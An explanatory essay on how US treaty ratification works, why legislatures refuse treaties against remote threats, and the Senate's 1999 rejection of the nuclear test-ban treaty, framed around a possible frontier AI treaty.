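# Why legislatures refuse treaties against distant threats, and what that means for a frontier AI treaty

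## How a treaty is ratified and the ways it can fail

A treaty is a binding agreement between states. Most modern treaties bind a state only after it ratifies them by formally declaring its consent, and in many countries the government may not ratify until a legislature has approved. A ratification failure occurs when a government signs a treaty but the state never becomes a party to it. The most cited failures are American. They include the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the US Senate voted down in 1999, and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which no president ever sent to the Senate. Commentators often cite these two as proof that legislatures will not accept burdens now to prevent a remote threat, meaning a danger that decision-makers see as far off, unlikely, scientifically disputed or outside anyone's experience. This claim now comes up in the debate over a frontier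 AI treaty, which would limit or supervise the development of the most capable AI systems. Whether the claim is true depends partly on what a legislature does when it refuses a treaty, and in the United States it can refuse in several ways.

### The American procedure

The US Constitution lets the president make treaties with the advice and consent of the Senate, the upper house of Congress, in which each of the fifty states has two seats. Two-thirds of the senators present must agree. The House of Representatives has no vote on treaties. *Treaties and Other International Agreements*, a reference study the Senate published in 2001, explains that the president ratifies a treaty, and only after the Senate approves it. News reports often say incorrectly that the Senate "ratified" a treaty.

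The president controls the first stage, negotiation. He chooses and instructs the negotiators and decides whether to sign the result. The framers of the Constitution seem to have expected the Senate, then a body of 26, to give advice during negotiations. George Washington tried this in August 1789, when he went to the Senate chamber to consult about treaties with the Southern Indians. Observers reported that he was so frustrated by the experience that he vowed never to repeat it (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*). Presidents now bring the Senate a finished text. Senators sometimes observe talks, especially on arms control and the environment, but in practice most of them can only accept what the negotiators agreed or block it.

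Signing a treaty ends the negotiation. The Secretary of State then submits the text to the president with a detailed analysis, and the president sends it to the Senate with a message asking for its advice and consent. This step has no deadline.

The treaty next goes to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, whatever its subject, and the committee usually holds a hearing and writes a report within a year or two. The committee can report the treaty to the full Senate favourably, unfavourably or without a recommendation, or it can do nothing. An ordinary bill dies when the two-year Congress ends, but a treaty stays before the committee from one Congress to the next, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). If the committee has reported the treaty but the Senate has not finished with it when a Congress ends, the treaty returns to the committee,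 which must report it again.

Once the committee reports a treaty, the majority leader, who heads the larger party in the chamber, arranges for the Senate to take it up. Senators may then amend its text, though they usually agree to skip that stage and turn to the resolution of ratification, the document by which the Senate gives its advice and consent. The resolution can carry conditions, which are requirements or statements that the Senate attaches to its approval. A reservation changes what the United States owes under the treaty, and the other party has to accept it. An understanding records how the Senate interprets a provision without altering it. Declarations state the Senate's opinion on related questions, and provisos deal with American law or procedure. The Senate can add any of these by a simple majority, but the resolution as a whole needs a two-thirds vote.

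After the Senate approves a treaty, it goes back to the president, who ratifies it by signing an instrument of ratification. Under established practice, Mulligan writes, the president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting any conditions the Senate attached to its approval. The president may also decline to ratify for any other reason, or reopen talks with the other parties.

The last step is entry into force. A treaty between two states normally takes effect when they exchange their instruments of ratification. A treaty among many states takes effect once the number of states set in its text have deposited theirs, and the text may also name particular states that must ratify. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 needed Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States as well as forty others. If a treaty requires money or changes in American law, both houses of Congress must also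 pass ordinary legislation, which gives the House a say even though it doesn't vote on ratification.

### What signature alone obliges a state to do

Decades can pass between signing a treaty and ratifying it. During that time, a signatory has a limited duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets out the general rules for treaties. It must refrain from acts that "would defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty it signed until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. Article 18, as quoted in Kritsiotis's *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose*, also covers a state that has ratified a treaty that is not yet in force.

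Lawyers disagree about how much this duty forbids. Bradley (2007), in *Unratified Treaties, Domestic Politics, and the U.S. Constitution*, argues from the drafting history that it forbids only acts that would substantially undermine the parties' ability to comply with the treaty, or to benefit from it, after ratification. The standard example is a state that signs a treaty to return certain objects and then destroys them before ratifying. Bradley is less certain about a state that signs a treaty to cut arsenals by some percentage and then secretly enlarges its own. On his reading, a state that signs a treaty against the death penalty but keeps executing people does not breach the duty, because it can still stop once it ratifies.

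Others hold that signing a treaty commits a state to its core provisions, or to all of it. The Clinton administration maintained that the United States still had to refrain from nuclear tests after the Senate rejected the test-ban treaty. From the opposite political side, Schaefer and Antonelli (1998) warned in *Why the Kyoto Signing Signals Disregard For Congress* that other countries would treat an American signature as binding. Bradley's narrow reading is more convincing, because ratification would have no purpose if signing already created the obligations.

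The United States has not ratified the Vienna Convention itself. In a message included in the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971), President Nixon urged senators to consent, but they never have. The executive branch still regards Article 18 as customary international law, which binds states through their general and consistent practice. A president can end the Article 18 duty by announcing that the United States will not join a treaty. Bill Clinton signed the treaty establishing the International Criminal Court on the last day of 2000, and in May 2002 George W. Bush's administration wrote to the UN Secretary-General that the United States did not intend to join. A president can also observe a treaty he refuses to ratify. Ronald Reagan abandoned ratification of SALT II, a nuclear arms agreement with the Soviet Union that Jimmy Carter had signed in 1979, but promised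 not to undercut it as long as the Soviets showed equal restraint.

### The two-thirds rule in numbers

A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. If all 100 vote, it needs 67 votes, and 34 senators can block it. These numbers depend on how many senators vote, but a treaty always needs at least two votes in favour for each vote against.

The Treaty of Versailles, which would have brought the United States into the League of Nations after the First World War, failed in the Senate on 19 March 1920 because it lacked a two-thirds majority. Forty-nine senators voted for it and 35 against, so it had 58 percent of the vote but was seven votes short of the 56 it needed. The test-ban treaty would have failed in 1999 even under simple majority rule, with 48 votes for and 51 against, according to *Senate Rejection of Test Ban Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved* (Dannheisser 1999).

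Neither party has held 67 Senate seats since the 1960s. A president whose party has 53 senators needs 14 votes from the other party even if all 53 support the treaty, and the 34 senators who can block it may come from as few as seventeen states.

### Five kinds of failure

**Rejection on the floor** is the most visible way for a treaty to fail, and the rarest. By 1999, the Senate had approved 1,523 treaties and rejected 21, including the Treaty of Versailles, according to the National Archives' *Panama Canal Treaty*. These figures understate how often treaties fail, because Senate leaders usually don't hold a vote they expect to lose. A lost vote isn't always final, because senators can keep the treaty technically pending through a motion to reconsider. It then goes back to the committee, where a later Senate may take it up.

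Most treaties that lack support **stall in committee**. Convention No. 87 of the International Labour Organization, on the right to organise, has been before the Senate since the late 1940s, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention No. 87 Concerning Freedom of Association* page dates the last action on it to 27 August 1949. Even a favourable committee report does not guarantee a vote. The committee approved the UN convention on discrimination against women in 1994 and again in 2002, but the full Senate did not act on it either time. Some treaties are ratified after long neglect. The United States signed the Geneva Protocol against gas and germ warfare in 1925 and ratified it in 1975, after two Republican administrations had reconsidered it and it finally had enough votes (Bunn and Rhinelander, 1999, *Senate CTBT Rejection Not The End*).

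**A president may never submit the treaty.** Clinton's administration signed the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1995 but did not send it to the Senate, apparently because it expected opposition. Such cases are the hardest to interpret because no senator has voted, so an observer cannot be certain whether the Senate would have refused. A change of president can also leave a treaty without a vote, as with SALT II.

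**The Senate can approve a treaty but attach conditions that defeat it.** It approved income-tax treaties with Thailand, signed in 1965, and Brazil, signed in 1967, but added reservations that the president or the other country would not accept, and neither treaty entered into force. Senators who firmly oppose a treaty have little need for this method, since 34 of them can block it by voting no. Conditions matter more to senators in the middle, who can demand them in exchange for their votes, and the outcome then depends on what they ask for. The Clinton administration negotiated nearly 30 conditions with Republican senators to win approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and the United States joined it.

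A treaty meant to last for decades can also fail after ratification, through **withdrawal**. The Senate approved the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted American and Soviet missile defences, and George W. Bush took the United States out of it in 2002 without a Senate vote. The Constitution does not say how the country leaves a treaty. Presidents have acted after a joint resolution of Congress, after a Senate vote, and alone. A president may therefore be able to withdraw without Congress from a treaty that needed 67 votes in the Senate, if all senators voted.

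### Agreements that avoid the Senate vote

An executive agreement is an international agreement that the president concludes without the Senate's advice and consent. It binds the United States under international law. Its authority comes from a statute passed by both houses of Congress, an earlier treaty, or the president's own constitutional powers.

This form has largely displaced the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023) cites scholars who estimate that treaties make up less than 7 percent of American international agreements since the Second World War era. The Senate rejected a 1932 treaty with Canada on a St. Lawrence waterway, but Congress later approved the St. Lawrence Seaway by legislation, which needs only ordinary majorities. Scholars dispute whether the Constitution reserves some subjects for treaties, and the courts have not settled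 the question, partly because judges have dismissed legal challenges over it as political. Congress's preference is one of eight factors the State Department weighs when it chooses the form.

### Why the best-known refusals are American

In a parliamentary system, such as Britain's or Canada's, the government holds office because a majority of the lower house supports it. The ministers who negotiate a treaty therefore lead most of the members who would vote on it, and a simple majority is normally enough to approve it. Members who defeat their own government on a major agreement risk forcing it from office. British law does not require a vote. Since 2010 the government has had to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and it may ratify if neither house objects.

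Parliaments sometimes refuse to approve treaties, mostly when the government lacks a disciplined majority. The French National Assembly stopped the treaty for a European Defence Community in August 1954, after Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France declined to make the vote a matter of confidence in his government. In 2019, when Theresa May led a minority government, the British House of Commons voted three times against the agreement on leaving the European Union.

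An American president has no such hold on the Senate. Voters elect him separately, senators of his own party can oppose him without forcing him from office, and the two-thirds rule makes him depend on his opponents even when his party is united. The famous refusals are therefore evidence about one chamber with an unusually demanding rule, and weaker evidence about legislatures in general. Parliamentary governments also turn treaties down, but they tend to do it earlier, when a cabinet decides not to sign, which leaves no voting record to study.

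## What makes a threat remote, and when refusing to pay is reasonable

A senator who votes against a treaty may be neglecting a real danger, or may have correctly judged that the treaty's burdens outweigh its benefits. The vote looks the same either way, so to tell which it is, an observer has to know what people mean when they call a danger remote and how much a treaty against it would be worth.

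### Five senses of "remote"

A danger can be remote because it is far in the future or because it is unlikely. Much of the damage from today's greenhouse gas emissions will come decades from now, after most of today's legislators have left office. An unlikely danger can still be immediate. A false alarm could start a nuclear war tomorrow, although on any given day it almost certainly won't. A future harm gets closer each year, while a small annual risk stays the same size but adds up over time. A danger with a 1 percent chance of occurring in any one year has about a 26 percent chance of occurring at least once in thirty years.

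A danger can also seem remote because experts dispute it. When one scientist puts a risk at 10 percent and another puts it near zero, a legislator has no agreed figure to act on, even if the harm would come soon. Or a danger can seem remote because nobody alive has experienced it. Nobody has lived through a nuclear war between two nuclear powers, and a town on a flood plain may not have flooded in living memory.

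Finally, a threat can be socially remote, meaning that the harm would fall on other people, such as foreigners or later generations. Psychologists call giving less weight to later generations intergenerational discounting. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) cite unaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals people did not intend, as a threat that could devastate a future society. They suggest that such threats rarely get priority over present ones partly because people are unsure what the distant future holds and what would help.

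In a survey experiment reported in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews found that people valued a policy's benefits less when they were delayed. This was in large part because respondents were unsure about the long term, including whether the policy would have its intended effects. According to *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys*, the standard methods for measuring how people value the future tend to mix their attitudes to time with their attitudes to risk. Someone who turns down a benefit in ten years may be impatient, or may doubt that it will arrive.

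### Low salience and doubt about the remedy

Commentators often blame remoteness for refusals that have other causes, such as low salience. Salience is how much a question weighs with voters and politicians when they act, and it can change a great deal while the danger stays much the same. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) cites two polls from New Orleans, which Hurricane Katrina flooded in 2005. In late 2006, 30 percent of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The polls asked slightly different questions, and Congress had voted money for levees in the meantime, so the drop overstates the change. Even so, the risk of another hurricane cannot have fallen nearly as much. Low salience makes a treaty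 easier for a minority of senators to block, whether the danger is near or far.

The other cause is doubt that the treaty would work. A senator can believe that a danger is near, likely and grave and still vote no because she expects other states to cheat or thinks the treaty limits the wrong thing. Such a vote is not proof of short-sightedness. Ordinary citizens have similar doubts. Jacobs and Matthews (2017), in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context*, argue that people who must pay now for a later public benefit are unsure whether officials will deliver it, partly because governments can go back on their promises. On their account, support for such policies depends on the institutions that would carry them out. This worry is stronger with a treaty, which also depends on foreign governments and the inspectors who check on them.

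### A test for when a treaty is worth its cost

Economists compare present costs with later benefits by discounting, which means converting a future sum into the smaller sum that has the same value today. At 5 percent a year, $105 next year is worth $100 now. By this method, a treaty is worth its cost if

q·p·L/(1+r)^T > present value of costs

If a harm has probability p and would cause a loss L, the expected loss is p·L. A treaty that removes only a share q of the risk has an expected benefit of q·p·L. If the harm is T years away, that benefit is worth q·p·L/(1+r)^T in today's money, where r is the discount rate.

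Governments have made estimates of this kind for real treaties, but invented numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose a danger has a 5 percent chance of causing a $20 trillion loss, and a treaty would halve that risk at a cost of $20 billion a year for ten years. The expected loss is $1 trillion, so the treaty's expected benefit is $500 billion. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the ten payments are worth about $154 billion today. If the harm is thirty years away, the benefit is worth about $116 billion today, which is less than the treaty costs. If the harm is five years away, the benefit is worth about $392 billion, more than twice the cost.

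| Years until the harm (T) | Share of risk removed (q) | Discount rate (r) | Benefit today | Cost today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.5 | 5% | $116 billion | $154 billion |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5% | $392 billion | $154 billion |
| 5 | 0.2 | 5% | $157 billion | $154 billion |
| 30 | 0.5 | 2% | $276 billion | $180 billion |

In the third row the harm is still five years away, but the treaty removes only a fifth of the risk and barely breaks even. Lowering q from 0.5 to 0.2 shrinks the benefit as much as postponing the harm by about nineteen years would. A legislature that thinks a treaty is weak can therefore refuse to act against a near danger because the benefit is too small, which is the same reason another refuses to act against a distant one. An observer can't tell from the refusal alone whether the legislature thought the treaty was weak or the danger was distant.

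The discount rate matters as much. At 2 percent, the treaty against the harm thirty years away is clearly worth its cost, and it breaks even at a little under 4 percent. One reason to discount is that money spent on a treaty could have earned a return elsewhere. Whether a government should also give less weight to people merely because they will live later is a moral question.

Experts disagree about p, the probability of the harm. If the treaty halves the risk, it passes the test for anyone who puts p above about 2 percent when the harm is five years away, or above nearly 7 percent when it is thirty years away. Two senators who trust different scientists can therefore both reason correctly and vote in opposite ways. L also varies, because a senator who counts only American losses will use a smaller figure than one who counts everybody's. A long run of years without the harm is some evidence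 that p is low, but a senator who gives a danger less weight only because nobody has lived through it is making a mistake.

The test understates the case for preventing catastrophes. It treats a 5 percent chance of losing $20 trillion as equal to a certain loss of $1 trillion, although most people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid ruin, as they do when they buy insurance. But a treaty can pass the test and still be a poor choice if a domestic law or a cheaper agreement would remove the same risk.

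### When it pays to wait

Senators who find the evidence thin may prefer to postpone a decision. Waiting has value because a state that learns in time that a danger was imaginary saves the whole cost of the treaty. If the harm is thirty years away and the discount rate is 5 percent, joining now loses about $39 billion, the difference between the treaty's cost and its benefit. Suppose ten years of research would settle whether the danger is real. There is a 95 percent chance that it isn't, and then the state pays nothing. In the other 5 percent of cases, the state joins in year ten and halves a loss that is by then certain. In today's money, waiting is worth about $111 billion on average, far better than joining now or never joining.

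Waiting for the knowledge works only if a government can finish the research and then negotiate, ratify and implement a treaty before the harm occurs. In the example, the treaty could take up to twenty years. If the harm were five years away and the research took two, only three years would remain, and the Senate's committee stage alone could take two of them.

If a late treaty works as well as an early one, the arithmetic favours waiting until the last safe moment, even if nobody learns anything in the meantime. Each year of delay makes the payments cheaper in today's money, while the benefit stays the same so long as the treaty arrives in time. In the example, a treaty that fails the test today would pass it in about six years because the harm would be closer. But late treaties often work less well. Greenhouse gases build up in the atmosphere, and states give up weapons they have already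 built less readily than weapons they have only planned. Where delay lowers q, the resulting loss can exceed the savings from waiting.

Waiting to learn more also fails when people would learn by suffering the harm. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, expected public indifference to global warming to correct itself as the damage became plain, but added that "such lessons may arrive too late for corrective action."

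### Dangers that people know only from description

Politicians may undervalue prevention even when a treaty passes the test. Weber, a psychologist then at Columbia University, offers one explanation. She argues that people take precautions more out of worry than calculation, and that they worry most about things that have happened to them.

Part of her evidence comes from a card experiment she ran with two colleagues. People chose between two decks and then drew a card for real money. Every card in one deck paid $9. In the other, 45 cards paid $10 and five paid nothing, so the average was also $9. Some people learned what the decks contained by turning over as many cards as they liked, and only 24 percent of them chose the sure $9. Others saw a chart of the payoffs and their odds, and 72 percent of them chose it. In another version, people chose between a certain $1 and a one-in-ten chance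 of $10. This time, 68 percent of those who had sampled the cards took the sure dollar, against 40 percent of those who saw the chart. In both versions, people who learned by experience gave the rare card less weight.

Weber's explanation is that people revise their impressions after each draw and give recent draws the most weight. A rare event usually hasn't happened recently, so they give it too little weight, and after it happens they give it too much for a while. She applies this to climate change, which by 2006 had caused few Americans any harm they could recognise. Distant harms are also abstract, while the sacrifices needed to avoid them are concrete and immediate. People discount a benefit steeply for the first year of delay and much less for each later year, whereas the test above uses a constant rate. The first payments under a treaty therefore look worse than they should.

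People may also have a limited capacity for worry. Weber describes a study in which Argentine farmers who read a forecast of bad weather for the coming season became more worried about the climate and less worried about politics, though the political situation had not changed. Similarly, a senator who has just voted on a war or a budget may have little concern left for a danger thirty years away.

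The card experiment can also support the opposite conclusion. The people who saw the chart were more careful about the rare loss, and legislators also learn about most distant dangers by description, through briefings and reports. Weber acknowledges that people often give a small probability too much weight when someone describes it to them. But she notes that they sometimes ignore it altogether, as when householders on flood plains turn down subsidised insurance, and she has only a conjecture about why they do one or the other. People can also fear hazards they haven't experienced. In the surveys she cites, nuclear fallout is among the hazards people dread most, though hardly any of them have encountered it.

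Evidence from real disasters also fits poorly with her view. If experience produces concern, victims of floods and storms should be more willing than others to pay for prevention. The political scientists Bechtel and Mannino surveyed more than 2,500 Americans and compared the disasters respondents reported with geographic data. Exposure to disasters did not predict support for spending on preparedness, according to WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021).

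Experiments by Dutt and Gonzalez on climate risk give Weber partial support. Participants who read a description of the risk took more risks when the harm came late than when it came early, but timing made no difference to those who learned about the risk from experience. Legislators also rely on description, so delay may affect them too. Weber's account is still better at explaining why the public does not demand prevention than at predicting how senators with expert staff will vote.

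### Voters who reward relief and not preparedness

A legislator who understands a danger may still see no advantage in preventing it. Healy and Malhotra, an economist and a political economist, looked for evidence of this in American spending on natural disasters. They compared relief, which helps people after a flood or storm, with preparedness, such as flood control, which reduces the damage beforehand. They combined data on federal spending and disaster damage with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties. They estimated how each kind of spending in the three years before an election changed the vote for the president's party, allowing for lasting differences between counties and for national swings in each election.

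Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. One extra vote cost an estimated $27,000 or so in relief, based on the effect of a 1 percent increase nationwide. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Government spending matched these incentives, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004. Bechtel and Mannino, in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, put the ratio of relief to preparedness spending at about thirty to one for 1985 to 2010.

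Preparedness spending nevertheless prevented far more damage than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that an extra dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in the next four-year election cycle alone. Counting later cycles, and assuming a 4 percent interest rate and projects that lose 6 percent of their value each year, they put the total at about $15. These figures are averages, and Healy and Malhotra note that the next dollar would probably prevent less damage, because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first. Still, a return of $15 leaves a lot of room for error.

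Healy and Malhotra also tested several explanations for the voters' indifference. Voters did not reward even projects that started and finished within one presidential term, so the reason was not just that an earlier president had begun the work. Large projects earned no more votes than small ones. Spending in the final year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, so voters were not simply forgetting. The evidence supported only the explanation that voters respond to money they receive themselves. Relief won votes when it went directly to individuals, but not when it was collective, such as grants to clear debris. Healy and Malhotra could not test this properly for preparedness, because only 0.4 percent of that spending went to individuals. Their result is discouraging for treaties, which protect everybody without giving anyone money.

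However, the election data do not show what voters want. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue that voters may favour prevention but fail to reward it because they never hear about it, whereas relief follows an event that fills the news. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for more prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention raised support for a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

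People can say they support prevention in a survey without having to act on it, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at ballots. Voters approved 82 percent of the eleven disaster-prevention measures that state legislatures had put to them at general elections, compared with 75 percent of all measures legislatures put to voters at general elections in a similar period. Eleven measures is a small sample, and legislatures may have proposed some of them after a disaster, when support was high. The survey respondents were also not a random sample of Americans. The study is easier to reconcile with Healy and Malhotra's than the two conclusions suggest. Gilens and colleagues told people what each governor had spent, while the voters Healy and Malhotra studied mostly had to find out for themselves, so those voters could approve of prevention and still give a president no credit for it.

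Rational voters could also behave in ways that look short-sighted. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model of elections in which politicians know their own motives and voters don't. In the model, even voters who are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention re-elect them at very high rates. This shows only that such behaviour is possible, but it means that low electoral rewards for prevention do not prove that voters are irrational.

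Healy and Malhotra studied presidential elections, but senators decide on treaties. When they repeated the analysis for Senate elections, preparedness again seemed to win no votes, but the estimates were too imprecise for a firm conclusion. Natural disasters also differ from most of the dangers that treaties address. They recur, so voters have repeated chances to see what prevention achieves, and governments can compensate the victims afterwards. If voters undervalue prevention even for natural disasters, they are unlikely to value it more for a danger that may come only once and leave nobody able to send relief.

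Politicians' beliefs about voters may matter more than what voters want. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, found that the American public was as interested in disaster preparedness as in relief, but state legislators typically think voters care more about relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. Politicians in other countries misjudge voters too. King's College London's *Politicians hold pessimistic view of voters' capabilities* reports that researchers interviewed almost 1,000 politicians and 12,000 citizens in eleven democracies, and found that in nearly every country politicians were more likely than citizens to describe voters as short-sighted.

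Over three years, Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023), in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, gave more than 1,500 elected politicians choices between short-term and long-term benefits. Politicians who thought that voters focus on the short term chose differently from those who thought that voters look further ahead. The time left until the next election made no detectable difference. If senators are like these politicians, a six-year term gives them less freedom to vote for distant benefits than its length suggests.

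## Doubt that the treaty would work: the test-ban vote of 1999

The senators who led the Senate's rejection of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty argued that it would do little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and would weaken the American arsenal in the meantime. They did not call the spread of these weapons a minor or distant danger, so the idea that voters seldom reward prevention does not account for their stated objections. In the cost-benefit test, they judged that the treaty would remove almost none of the risk and that its costs would be high. Their critics called these arguments a cover for a Republican majority that wanted to humiliate Bill Clinton.

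### What the treaty bans and who must ratify it

The treaty prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". A 1963 treaty had already barred tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the new one extended the ban to underground tests. It has no end date, but a state may withdraw if it decides that its supreme interests require it. The treaty doesn't oblige anyone to give up existing weapons, but it hinders the development of new ones, because a government that can't test a design can't be sure that it works. This matters most for two-stage thermonuclear warheads, which use a small nuclear explosion to set off a much larger one and can be light enough to fit on a missile.

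The treaty provides for a network of 321 stations, the International Monitoring System, to catch violators. Some record vibrations in the ground, others pick up sound in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air, and the rest sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. A state that suspects a test can also request an on-site inspection, which at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must approve.

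The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. All of them had nuclear power or research reactors when negotiators finished the text in 1996. At the time of the Senate vote, 26 of them had ratified, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing*. Russia and China had signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed. American ratification could not have brought the treaty into force by itself, so its value depended on how many of the others would follow.

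The United States would have given up less by ratifying than the debate suggested. It had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, when Congress imposed a moratorium. It was already spending about $4.5 billion a year on stockpile stewardship, a programme that replaces test explosions with inspections, laboratory experiments and computer simulation. Ratification would have made not testing a lasting obligation instead of a policy that any president could drop.

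### Two years of delay and twelve days of debate

Clinton was the first leader to sign the treaty, in September 1996, and he sent it to the Senate a year later. It went to the Foreign Relations Committee, whose chairman, Jesse Helms of North Carolina, opposed it. In January 1998 Helms wrote to Clinton that he would hold no hearings until the administration had submitted the Kyoto Protocol and a set of amendments to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He opposed those too and wanted the chance to defeat them.

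The administration did not press Helms hard. Daryl Kimball, who led a coalition of groups campaigning for the treaty, writes in the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* that officials were busy with the enlargement of NATO and hoped that the Russian parliament would approve another arms treaty, START II, which would have let them send Helms the missile-defence amendments. The parliament did not approve it. Clinton's impeachment trial and the air war against Yugoslavia then took up the first half of 1999. A Senate subcommittee outside Helms's control did hold a hearing on the treaty in March 1998, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998).

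In the spring of 1999 Jon Kyl, a Republican senator from Arizona, and a few allies began sounding out Republican colleagues to count votes against the treaty, avoiding anyone who might talk about the effort. They prepared briefing books and arranged meetings with James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defense who opposed the treaty. Kyl later said that by 14 September, 34 senators had agreed to vote no, enough to block the treaty. By the end of the month he had 42.

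The Democrats did not know about this, and the polls encouraged them. *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification* (Kimball, 1999) cites a survey from June of that year in which 82 percent of Americans, and 80 percent of Republicans, wanted the Senate to approve the treaty. On 20 July all 45 Democratic senators signed a letter asking for hearings. Helms refused, and sarcastically invited Byron Dorgan of North Dakota, the treaty's most insistent supporter, to help him get the Kyoto Protocol submitted. In September Dorgan threatened to obstruct the Senate's routine business until the treaty reached the floor.

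Late that month the Democrats prepared a non-binding resolution calling for a vote by 31 March 2000. They thought it unlikely that Trent Lott, the majority leader, would respond by calling a vote at once, but he proposed holding one on 7 October after ten hours of debate. The Democrats bargained for more time, and on 1 October they accepted 14 hours of general debate, one amendment for each party and a vote as early as 12 October.

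Democrats accepted these poor terms partly because they had demanded a vote all summer and would have looked foolish turning one down. Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, argued that if the treaty was going to fail, the world should at least know who was responsible. Some Democrats also expected moderate Republicans to be unwilling to vote against the treaty in public. Accounts differ on whether the White House went along with the decision or advised against it.

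Committees heard witnesses on three days, from 5 to 7 October. On the last day of the debate, Lott claimed that the Senate usually debated a treaty for only a day or two (Congressional Record, 1999). Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, answered that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had taken eight days of hearings and 18 days on the floor, and that a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had taken 23 days of hearings and nine on the floor.

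By 5 October both parties knew the treaty would fail, and most senators would have preferred not to vote. Sixty-two of them, including 24 Republicans, signed a letter asking for a postponement. Lott wanted Clinton to request the delay in writing and to promise not to bring the treaty back during his presidency. Clinton sent the request but would not make the promise. Lott and Daschle then settled on softer wording, but changing the schedule required the consent of all 100 senators, and Kyl, Helms and a few others refused.

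On 13 October the Democrats tried to keep the Senate from returning to the treaty. Every Republican voted to go ahead, including the four who supported the treaty, and the motion passed 55 to 45. That evening the treaty lost 48 to 51, 19 votes short of the 67 it needed. No Democrat voted against it, although Robert Byrd of West Virginia voted "present".

### Whether old warheads would still work

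The opponents worried most about the American arsenal. A nuclear warhead has thousands of parts, some of them radioactive, and as these decay they change the materials around them. Kyl told the Senate on 8 October, in a speech printed in the Congressional Record (1999), that designers had expected warheads to last about 20 years. Until 1992 this had mattered little, because new designs replaced the old ones before age became a problem. A test ban would end that replacement. Engineers could remake worn parts, but some old manufacturing methods had disappeared and some records were incomplete. Kyl also read from a letter by six former secretaries of defense, who warned that confidence in the stockpile "would inevitably decline" over the coming decades, and that the weapons would then deter enemies less.

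He also argued that a test ban would make it harder to protect warheads against accidents. The laboratories had invented six safety features, such as explosives that do not go off when someone drops the warhead, but only one of the nine warhead types had all six, and one type had none. Engineers would need tests to confirm that a warhead still worked after they added the missing features.

Kimball replied that the existing warheads already met the modern standard for preventing accidental nuclear explosions. The military had considered 15 more tests to improve the safety of three warhead types and decided they were not worth the cost.

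The two sides used different evidence on ageing. Kyl cited a 1987 report by the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, one of the three that design and maintain American nuclear weapons. It found that about a third of the designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems, and that in three-quarters of those cases only testing had revealed the problem. Kimball cited a 1996 study by all three laboratories, which listed some 830 defects in stockpiled weapons between 1958 and 1993. Tests had revealed fewer than 1 percent of them. One of the 387 tests since 1970 had detected a flaw due to age. Inspectors had found the rest by taking apart a random sample of warheads each year.

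These figures can both be right. Livermore counted designs and included those that had never worked properly, while the later study counted individual defects. The record on ageing is more relevant for a country that planned to keep old designs it had already tested many times. Still, 1 percent of 830 is up to eight defects that only a test uncovered, and one of them could be serious. Richard Lugar, a Republican from Indiana, pointed out that the arsenal would soon have nine warhead types, down from 30 in 1985, so a single fault could disable a large part of it.

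Witnesses also disagreed about whether engineers could rebuild warheads reliably. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had worked on nuclear weapons since 1950, told the Foreign Relations Committee that parts made to the original specifications would be "as good as the day they were first made". John Nuckolls, a former director of Livermore, thought that rebuilding could copy old defects and add new ones, partly because people with testing experience were leaving. Neither could prove his case, since nobody had yet tried to maintain an arsenal for decades without tests.

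The laboratory directors could have settled the question, but their support for the treaty came with doubts and conditions. In February 1998 they issued a statement supporting it. On 7 October 1999 they told the Armed Services Committee that the country was entering "uncharted waters" and that nobody could guarantee stewardship would succeed. Bruce Tarter of Livermore called stewardship an excellent bet but not a sure thing. When Carl Levin, a Democrat, pressed them, they said they supported the treaty if Congress fully funded stewardship and the Senate adopted six safeguards that Clinton had proposed. Under one safeguard, the president would be prepared to withdraw if the secretaries of defense and energy told him that they could no longer certify an essential warhead.

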